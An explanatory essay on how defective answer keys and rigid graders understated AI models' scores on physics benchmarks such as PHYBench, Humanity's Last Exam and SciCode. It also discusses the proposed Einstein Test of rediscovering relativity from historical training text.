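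Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to the level of the Physics Olympiad, and PRISM-Physics has more advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of condensed matter, such as magnets and superconductors, and CritPt has research-level questions from most areas of physics. Every question is meant to have one definite final answer, which a model may reach by any method.

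The reviewers gave each case one of three labels. "Model error" means that the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. "Grader error" means that the question and key are sound but the grader rejected a right answer. "Benchmark error" means that the question or key is defective, for example because the key's answer is wrong or the question omits an assumption that a solver needs and can't infer.

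| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases (6%) were model errors, but that total mixes two kinds of count. On the first four benchmarks, the reviewers looked at 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, after up to five attempts each on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the other two. On CMT-Benchmark they reviewed all 50 questions, and on CritPt the 56 (out of 70) for which they had experts. The 51 benchmark errors on those last two benchmarks are defective questions, regardless of how the model answered. The 250 failed questions are the better guide to how often a fail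 is the model's fault, and 12 of them (4.8%) were model errors.

The reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model had gone wrong too, so not every benchmark error was a wrongful fail. An ambiguous question may also have no single correct answer to reject. All 95 grader errors were wrongful fails, as were an unknown number of the 143 benchmark errors among the 250 failed questions. Ansari and colleagues report that the model often had a correct solution where the key was wrong.

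### The rope and the honeycomb

A PHYBench question illustrates a grader error. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth horizontal surface, and a rope around them at the height of their centres ties them together. A fourth identical ball sits on top. Each ball weighs P. What is the tension T in the rope?

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, which fixes all the angles. Each lower ball pushes on the top ball with a force N, at an angle to the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). The vertical parts of the three forces have to carry the weight P, so 3N√(2/3) = P, which gives N = P/√6. The horizontal part of this force, N/√3 = P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outwards. The two stretches of rope that leave each ball make an angle of 60° with each other and together pull the ball inwards with a force of √3·T. Setting the inward and outward forces equal gives

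T = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The key has T = (√6/18)P, which is what you get by multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6. Both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader, a program that scores a formula by how much editing it would take to turn it into the key's formula, gave the model zero. On PRISM-Physics, another program rejected a set of answers about an Olympic diver that differed from the key only in notation, and the reviewer wrote, "The two responses are identical."

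A CritPt question about the Kitaev honeycomb model is an example of a benchmark error. In this model, quantum spins sit on a honeycomb lattice, and neighbours interact differently along each of three bond directions. In the question, all three interaction strengths are 1, and the lattice has 3 × 2 cells with periodic boundaries, so opposite edges join up. The answer must give the number of ground states (states of lowest energy), the number of these in the "flux-free sector", and their energy to three decimal places.

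The question never writes out the formula for the energy. Some physicists write the interaction with Pauli matrices σ, whose possible values are +1 and −1, and others with spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of these together, and

S·S = (σ/2)(σ/2) = σ·σ/4,

so the energy in one convention is four times the energy in the other. The number of ground states is the same in both, because scaling every energy by the same factor doesn't change which states are lowest. A solver can therefore understand the physics perfectly, choose the convention that the key's author didn't have in mind, and fail on the last part. The reviewer repaired the question by adding the formula

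H = −Σσˣσˣ − Σσʸσʸ − Σσᶻσᶻ,

with one sum for each bond direction and a note that σ stands for the Pauli matrices. The three questions themselves stayed the same.

Some answer keys were wrong. One HLE question concerns the angles between four stars as seen by two observers in relative motion, and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2. No cosine is greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the key must be wrong whatever the angles are. Anyone with school mathematics can check this. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer found that the key's author had derived the correct expression and then made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

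The key to one UGPhysics question looks right but is wrong. The question is whether a particle on a spring, with friction below the critical level, can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than it would at the critical level. The key's answer is no, which fits the familiar rule that critical damping is fastest. The model answered yes, and the reviewer agreed with it. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but a particle with less friction can reach the equilibrium position sooner and then swing past it. An examiner who remembered the rule but forgot its condition would have been quite sure that the model was wrong.

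In each of these cases, the model applied ordinary mechanics, relativity and quantum theory more carefully than the people who wrote the questions. It did not reject an accepted theory in any of them. The reviewers found defects in 60% of the CMT-Benchmark questions and 38% of the CritPt questions they examined. Those error rates are very high for exam questions, but they are almost no evidence about whether general relativity fails within its tested range.

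### Where the extra marks came from

Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions, used a language model to compare every answer with the key, and tested the models again. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Sol. Scores are averages over four attempts at each question (five for the original CritPt score), and the last column is each score multiplied by the number of questions.

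| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Average number of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

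On HLE-Physics, the score rose by 31 points even though slightly fewer answers were accepted, so the whole gain comes from removing 86 questions. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but the reviewers had looked only at questions the model failed, so any defective question on which it had matched the answer key stayed in the test. GPT-5.6-Sol had already passed 104 of the 116 remaining questions when the team was choosing what to review. If 30 of those were also defective, and the model had full marks on them, removing them would lower the corrected score from 79% to 71%.

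The gains on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics differ in that they came mainly from replacing a program that couldn't recognise equivalent formulas with a better grader. Accepted answers tripled on one exam and rose fivefold on the other. Goel and colleagues found that language models can be poor judges, but deciding whether two formulas are equal is much easier than grading an answer without a key.

CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. Experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The same grader marked the answers before and after the review, and the model's score still rose by 26 points.

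CritPt has the largest gain among the expert-written benchmarks and the least certain explanation. Its official solutions are secret, and its evaluation service reports only a total score, so the reviewers solved 56 of the questions themselves and graded GPT-5.6-Sol against their own solutions. It scored 82.6% with the original wording and 87.5% after they repaired 19 questions and dropped two. About 50 points of the 55-point gain therefore came before anyone changed a question. The 14 unreviewed questions can't account for most of the gain, because even if the model had failed all 14 in the official evaluation, it would have scored only about 40% there on the other 56.

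Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in how the two groups evaluated the model. Ansari and colleagues suspect grading mistakes like those on PHYBench. Errors in the secret solutions would also create a gap, and differences in the tools the model could use might too. The AI company Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. That result makes the Yale figure more believable, although it came from a different model and a different grader.

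### How far to trust the reviewers

Physics PhD students reviewed the failed questions from the first four benchmarks. Two of them independently labelled 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same label 71% of the time. A third reviewer settled the 56 disagreements. In 34 of these, the first two had disagreed only about whether to blame the grader or the benchmark, so neither had blamed the model alone. In the remaining 22, one of them had blamed the model. Even if the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 22, model errors would have made up at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%.

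A bigger worry is that these reviewers' judgments may not have been independent, because each saw a preliminary review written by an AI model along with the question, the key and the answer. If that model shared GPT-5.6-Sol's mistakes, its review could have led them to blame the key. No reviewers worked without the AI review, so we can't tell how much it affected their judgments. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, only one expert reviewed each question. The experts could use AI tools, but were told to sketch a solution before looking at the key and to verify everything independently.

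The audit also didn't examine 252 questions that the model passed, so it can't show how often the model earned a mark by matching a wrong answer key. Other teams' reviews of whole benchmarks help fill this gap.

### How Humanity's Last Exam collected wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions on over a hundred subjects. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions. A question could advance only if the leading models of the time failed it. This was meant to select hard questions, but it also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

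The Humanity's Last Exam team logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that would defeat the models, and about 13,000 questions did so. As a rough illustration, suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5% had wrong answer keys. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would have counted as defeating the models, making up about 27% of the 13,000. People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions and chose the final set. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. It also describes a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which used human review and AI analysis to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research and found about 29% wrong or misleading.

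*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, covered the whole exam. It certified 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrected questions had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and the team certified a question only when it had positive evidence that the question was sound, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the answer keys were wrong.

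On average, models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the final answer, the models gained 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. The 14% is relevant to the gap in the Yale audit because some of those marks were probably for matching answers that turned out to be wrong, so faulty questions do sometimes help a model. The large net gain suggests that faulty questions hurt models much more often.

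Zhai and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. When the team repaired a defective question, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, so unusually low confidence may point to an unclear question. When the answer key is wrong, the model is confident but gets marked wrong. On the changed questions, a measure of the mismatch between GPT-5.2's confidence and its results fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Testers who can't recheck a whole exam could start with the questions that a normally reliable model fails with high confidence.

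The two audits classified physics questions differently. Zhai and colleagues judged only 30% of the problem statements valid among the physics questions that failed their first check, but they classed most of the others as uncertain, not wrong. The Yale reviewers found the question or answer key defective in 86 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions they examined. Physicists may disagree about whether a missing assumption is a fatal gap or a convention that everyone in the subfield knows. The number of benchmark errors an audit finds therefore depends partly on how strict its reviewers are.

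### Correct programs that failed their tests

SciCode is a benchmark that asks models to turn research-level science into working numerical code. By mid-2026 its scores had stopped rising. The strongest models scored close to 60%, and GPT-5.6-Sol tied with its predecessor at 56%. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could cause correct solutions to fail, while only eight made a test too weak, which could let wrong solutions pass.

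One test required such close numerical agreement with the answer key that rounding alone made every correct program fail. Another required a program to reproduce a particular sequence of random numbers, although the scientific question was only whether its average energy was close to the known value for helium. The answer key for a third had −2 in a formula where +2 belonged. Hu and colleagues estimate that 150 of the 192 harmful defects were recognisable only to someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics.

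SciCode's scoring rule made the damage worse because a model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every step, and problems average four or five steps. The harmful defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. After the corrections, twelve models' scores on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Apart from the corrections, both runs used the same problems and grading procedure, so dropped questions can't explain the gain, although they can on HLE-Physics. Seed 2.1 Pro also fell from first place to sixth.

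Caution is warranted because Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves and because the high scores depend on expert-written background material that comes with each problem. Without that material, the three leading models they tested solved only 52% to 66% of the whole problems.

### When the model corrected the experts

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took more care over the questions in *TheoPhysEval* and still ran into the same problem. They asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics. Many contributors took a result from one of their own recent papers and changed the setting, so that the new answer couldn't be looked up or guessed. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

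OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors about those problems, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions, although few people could have been better qualified to write them. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation whose solution is a given curve. That problem relies on a loose reading of its wording, and no other model solved it.

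Here too, the search for errors began with answers that disagreed with the key. This matters less than on HLE-Physics, because most of the answers are long numbers, and a wrong number will hardly ever match a wrong key by luck. The expert and the model would have to make the same mistake, which is possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. Each model also had only one run, so the score of 49 could easily have been one or two problems higher or lower.

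Models sometimes object to a question instead of answering it, and these objections also need checking. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data, and offers three options. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the answer couldn't be determined. The answer key gives 33 nanoseconds, but the reviewer agreed with the model. Astra, working without web access, rejected two TheoPhysEval problems as impossible, but both had solutions.

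### The errors that remained

Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions on which at most one of GPT-5.6-Sol's four attempts was accepted, even after the corrections. On one, the model correctly found the symmetry factors of three diagrams, 48, 16 and 128. The task was to add them, which gives 192, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals, which gives about 0.09. On another, it accepted a claim that a certain system is superconducting, overlooking an explicitly allowed case in which electrons can't hop between sites.

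A third question concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. The model used the fragments' landing positions to locate the centre of mass, but the fragments can land at different times, so those positions don't describe the system at any one moment. In all three examples, the model had the relevant knowledge of physics but misread the task or applied a rule outside its conditions. When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, one of the first things to check is whether it answered the question the examiner asked.

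Good exam results haven't yet led to discoveries in physics. Ansari and colleagues set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of setup that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but the agents didn't fully solve any of them. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a promising question and made it precise. In their experience, which they haven't backed with measurements, current agents are poor at choosing such questions and at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when stuck. If they are right, a score of 90% on a corrected exam is good evidence that a system can calculate, but much weaker evidence that it would have good reasons for rejecting a theory.

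### What faulty keys do to capability estimates and training

A faulty answer key can lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. On CritPt, the correction added 55 points for GPT-5.6-Sol but only 23 for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, and the gap between them grew from 27 points to 59. On CMT-Benchmark, however, both models gained about 26 or 27 points.

People outside the field rely on these scores. "Humanity's Last Exam" offers its benchmark as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers, and the UK AI Security Institute includes SciCode in its evaluations. Anyone who trusted the published scores in mid-2026 would have wrongly concluded that the best models still struggled with advanced physics and had stopped improving at scientific code. A government that used such scores to decide when a system needs stricter safeguards could act too late.

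Developers also train models on questions with answer keys. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for scores on flawed benchmarks could reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. They didn't measure this effect, but we can easily work out roughly what would happen with the questions above.

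The effect on training depends on whether the model ever gives the key's answer. No sensible solution to the question about the four stars ends in −√2, so every attempt would fail. Many training methods compare attempts at the same question, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that question. The question about friction would do more harm. Suppose the model gives the correct "yes" in eight attempts out of ten and the key's "no" in the other two. Only the two wrong attempts receive a reward, so training pushes the model towards "no", and its score on that question rises as it gives the correct answer less often. The rope question would mostly teach the model to write fractions the way the key does, which is harmless.

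The most damaging errors are therefore the plausible ones, such as a textbook rule stated without the condition it depends on. They are also the hardest to find, because once a model has learned to match the answer key, its answers no longer differ from the key in ways that would lead someone to check it. Ansari and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove every error from a large benchmark, and advise developers to use training methods that can tolerate some wrong answers.

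## The Einstein Test: asking a machine to rediscover relativity

Even a corrected physics exam tests only for answers that its writers derived from accepted theories. Such an exam in 1904 would have given marks for saying that time runs at the same rate for everyone and that light travels through the ether, an invisible medium filling all of space. Einstein's special theory of relativity discarded both ideas a year later. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving a machine only what people knew before such a breakthrough and seeing whether it can make the breakthrough itself. To pass, the machine has to reject a theory that nearly every expert of the period accepted, but replace it with one that today's experts accept.

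### How the test works

The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a committee of scientists, historians of science and AI experts. The committee reveals which breakthrough it has chosen only after this submission, so nobody can tune the system for that case. The committee then supplies a dataset of everything people knew before the breakthrough and nothing from afterwards, and the system trains on it.

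Next, the system gets a set of questions. Historians have to find out what puzzled the discoverers before the discovery, and phrase it without hinting at the answer or even that one exists. The system can ask for experiments while it works, and a separate team supplies the results if the experiments were possible at the time. It can also invent new apparatus, though the team may refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did. The run ends when the system gives up or says it has an answer, and the committee compares that answer with the historical one.

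Under the 2025 rules, a system passes if its ideas are "formally equivalent to or encompass" those of the original theory. A revised version from May 2026 changes this to "formally equivalent to, or superseding". Benrimoh and colleagues chose physics and mathematics because people can usually prove or verify discoveries there. A committee should then be able to recognise the same idea even if a machine reached it by another route and wrote it in other symbols. They expect this to be harder in other sciences and perhaps less meaningful in art. They also exclude discoveries that came from luck, such as penicillin, or from exhaustive search.

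Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a simpler version at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would treat success as a sign of true AGI. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, discusses another of his versions, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the target is special relativity.

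### What the cutoff and the questions give away

A few years' difference in the cutoff can change what the test measures. General relativity grew out of the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) dates this idea to 1907, when Einstein was finishing a review article on relativity. He included it in the review, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A complete library of physics up to 1911 would contain the founding idea of general relativity. A machine given that library would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime and the final equations, which took Einstein until November 1915. But to test whether the machine could come up with the equivalence principle, the committee would need to stop the library at about 1906.

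The questions can also leak parts of the theory. In one sample question, Benrimoh and colleagues ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. The question therefore gives the system a concept that, according to Zahavy, Einstein introduced himself to show that his new definition of time had real consequences.

Einstein would have failed the 1911 version in 1913. That year he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory with the wrong equations. They had considered equations very close to the right ones, but rejected them because they mistakenly thought these conflicted with Newton's theory in weak gravity. Zahavy writes that Einstein at first believed only details remained. Under the rules, the run ends if the system asserts that a wrong answer is correct, so Einstein's run would have ended two years before he found the right equations.

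Giving partial credit for how close a system gets to a physical quantity such as an orbit, a measure Benrimoh and colleagues suggest, can favor the worse theory. Einstein's 1913 draft theory accounts for only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained precession in Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory can account for all 43 if we add an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which astronomers called Vulcan, and choose its mass and orbit to fit. Scored on Mercury alone, a system that proposed Vulcan would beat one that had reached Einstein's draft, although the draft was much closer to general relativity.

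### Would Lorentz pass?

Suppose the committee chooses special relativity and the system submits the ether theory of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths, expecting the Earth's motion through the ether to delay one beam more than the other. They found no difference. Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected difference.

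Suppose a laboratory has two perpendicular arms, each 150 metres long. If the laboratory is at rest in the ether, light takes 1 microsecond to travel along either arm and back. If the laboratory moves through the ether at 60% of the speed of light, in the direction of one arm, the two times differ. Light on the crosswise arm has to travel diagonally to keep up, so its round trip takes 1.25 microseconds. Light on the lengthwise arm approaches the far mirror at only 40% of its normal speed, then approaches its starting point at 160% on the way back, so its round trip takes 1.5625 microseconds. Michelson and Morley were looking for a much smaller version of this difference.

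Lorentz's shortening factor is √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the laboratory's speed and c is the speed of light. At this speed the factor is 0.8. The lengthwise arm shrinks to 120 metres and its round trip also takes 1.25 microseconds, so the difference disappears. If moving clocks slow down by the same factor, the laboratory's clock shows 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 microsecond, as it would at rest, so nobody inside can detect the motion.

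Einstein's theory predicts the same readings and uses the same equations. One of them gives the time t′ in the moving laboratory:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest. Zahavy notes that earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time", while for Einstein it was simply time. In Lorentz's theory, clocks at rest in the ether show the true time and all others are wrong. In Einstein's, each steadily moving observer's time is as good as any other's and there is no need for an ether.

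A system that believed Lorentz's ether theory would say that special relativity is incorrect. It would still get every calculation on a relativity exam right, and no experiment could prove it wrong. Physicists prefer Einstein's theory because it explains the same facts with fewer assumptions.

A system that proposes Lorentz's theory passes if the committee requires equivalent predictions, but fails if it requires equivalent ideas, which is the word in the 2025 rules. Under Einstein's first postulate, the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers, whereas Lorentz singles out one of them as truly at rest. The theory also fails Benrimoh and colleagues' definition of a breakthrough, which requires concepts that were not present beforehand in any appreciable form, because the ether was already in every textbook. Lorentz had also published most of his theory by 1904, so the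 system may have copied it from a dataset that ends just before Einstein's 1905 paper.

A committee could learn more by then asking whether an unstable particle that decays through some undiscovered force will last longer when it moves fast. Einstein's theory predicts that it will, whatever the force. Lorentz explained the shortening by assuming that the forces holding matter together change with motion in the same way as electric forces, so his theory gives the same answer only if the system assumes that every force, including those not yet discovered, behaves like the electric one. A system that adds this assumption has accepted Einstein's principle for everything anyone can measure, and its ether no longer affects its predictions. Without the assumption, its theory is weaker because it doesn't predict the longer lifetime that physicists have since observed in such particles.

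Djajadikerta adds that both theories initially explained the data about equally well, and that Einstein's won because it was more fruitful. Its best-known result, the equivalence of mass and energy, came from taking the new account of space and time seriously. The committee knows this only from hindsight, since a system's answer doesn't show how useful its theory will later be. I think it is fairest to record separate results for predictions and principles, and to set the standard for each before the run. Benrimoh and colleagues allow for this, because they ask whoever proposes a case to state what would count as equivalent.

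### Recognising something better than relativity

The word "superseding" covers a system that outdoes Einstein, but the committee would have to recognize such a system. Anyone who knows the mathematics can check that the equations of general relativity reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak and unchanging and motion is slow. The committee could check whether a submitted theory reduces to general relativity under certain conditions in the same way.

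The testers also have an advantage that Einstein's colleagues lacked. With a 1911 cutoff, they have over a century of measurements that the system has never seen, from the 1919 eclipse to the gravitational waves of colliding black holes. They can require the system to predict a number for each measurement before anyone compares its equations with Einstein's. If all the predictions are correct, the theory is accurate within the tested range, however odd it looks.

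But suppose the theory matches every measurement so far and differs from general relativity only close to a black hole's horizon. That difference means the two aren't formally equivalent, and nobody can yet say that the theory supersedes general relativity, because nobody has measured what happens there. Read literally, the pass rule would fail the theory, even though a new and better theory of gravity would probably look just like this when it first appeared. The system could ask for the deciding experiment, but the team may refuse anything much more expensive than what Einstein needed. The rule would work better if it also passed any theory at least as accurate as the historical one wherever people have checked.

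The committee's own training is another obstacle. Djajadikerta argues that reviewers tend to score a truly new framework badly, because they judge it by how well it agrees with established results and whether it looks like a plausible contribution. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) raises a harder case, in which a discovery rests on new mathematics that the machine can't explain to people. Experts might then struggle to recognise the discovery at all. Committing to figures in advance would help here too, as in Goldman's eclipse example.

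### Models that have read only old books

The best AI systems can't take the test because they have all read about relativity. Telling one to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, keeps the modern model and restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. That makes recitation harder, but a model that has read thousands of accounts of relativity may well still recognise it. The cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch on old text.

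Michael Hla, an independent researcher, ran this test on Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written before 1900. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises Philip Ball's feature about the test in the journal *Nature*. Hla hoped the model would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating elevator.

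The model mostly failed. It imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related. Its best suggestion, about the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles the light quanta that Einstein introduced in 1905, but Einstein also said that each quantum's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, and deduced how the energy of the ejected electrons should change with the light's colour. The model's suggestion predicts nothing measurable, so it wouldn't pass the test. It also stands out only in hindsight, since a physicist in 1900 would have had little reason to pick it out from the model's many other suggestions.

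Hla's trial was easier than the Einstein Test in one respect, because the elevator story already contains the equivalence principle. The model still couldn't use it, probably mainly because of its size. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several such models ordinary school science questions from the ARC benchmark, which has an easier and a harder part. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

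| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla's model) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | modern text | 77.4% | 51.6% |

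Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of these questions use words or facts that are newer than its training data, so the comparison is a little unfair. Even so, a model with these scores is unlikely to rediscover relativity.

TypewriterLM has a better cutoff for Hassabis's version of the test, but its library contains little physics. Luo and colleagues built the library from English texts, nearly 98% of them books from Harvard's collections and only 0.13% papers from the Royal Society. Einstein and many of the physicists he was responding to published in German.

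Talkie-1930 is larger, but its training text runs to the end of 1930, 15 years after people began writing about general relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention Hassabis's question as an example of what such models might one day answer. For Talkie, they suggest later targets, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1935 helicopter patent. Talkie is still far from making such discoveries. When shown sample programs in the modern language Python, it managed to write a decoder by copying the matching encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus.

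Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The model also picked up some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but old books can be recorded under the wrong date or contain modern introductions and footnotes. Modern AI tools transcribe old pages more accurately than conventional tools, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Conventional tools make so many mistakes that training on their transcriptions is only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raises that to 70%.

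Modern influence can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well Talkie followed instructions, and training raised Talkie's average mark from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier, smaller Talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots. If developers used a judge trained on relativity to mark a model's physics during training, they might unintentionally reward steps towards Einstein's theory. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an answer in their training examples to come from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

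To check for leaks, they measured how much 2,344 historical events surprised each model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description of the event) / length in bytes.

P is the probability the model gives to the text, so unlikely text gets a high value. For models trained on old text, surprise was higher for events after their cutoff, while for a modern model it stayed fairly level across the centuries. This suggests that little text from after the cutoffs got into the training data. But one later preface mentioning that matter curves spacetime might be enough to spoil the test, and it would hardly change an average over thousands of events.

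Larger models are on the way. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be much better than Talkie but still years behind the best systems. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text can't compete with commercial ones even at writing answers that fit the period, although none was fully persuasive.

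### Who asks the question

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that exams reward the wrong skill. He was a straight-A student who could anticipate his examiners, but he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam consist of hard questions with known answers, whereas a breakthrough begins when someone asks whether everybody is wrong. He makes a comparison with the board game Go, according to Fortune (2025), saying that mastering the rules is impressive but inventing such a game would be a greater achievement.

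Part of Wolf's case is out of date. He wrote that language models hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but Shalyt and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields. This example doesn't refute Wolf's narrower point, because Erdős had asked the question and the model only had to answer it.

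The Einstein Test doesn't fully meet Wolf's objection either, because historians write the questions. This may not matter much for special relativity, since the puzzle about light was well known, but finding the question was a large part of the achievement of general relativity. Zahavy points out that Newton's theory faced no crisis in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, and astronomers attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A committee that asked for a theory of gravity in which all observers have equal standing would be doing much of Einstein's work for the machine. Wolf would prefer to test a model on a recent discovery it hasn't read about and see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He admits that this is difficult with models that have read nearly everything.

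Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that today's language models could pass Hassabis's version. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction alone couldn't have produced it either, because someone has to supply the premises. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's physical assumptions, but that it lacks the abduction that produced those assumptions, which Einstein reached by imagining how it would feel to fall.

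Some evidence supports the part about induction. Djajadikerta describes a model that learned from ten million simulated solar systems to predict orbits accurately, but acquired no concept of gravity. Zhang reports similar work in which a model arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

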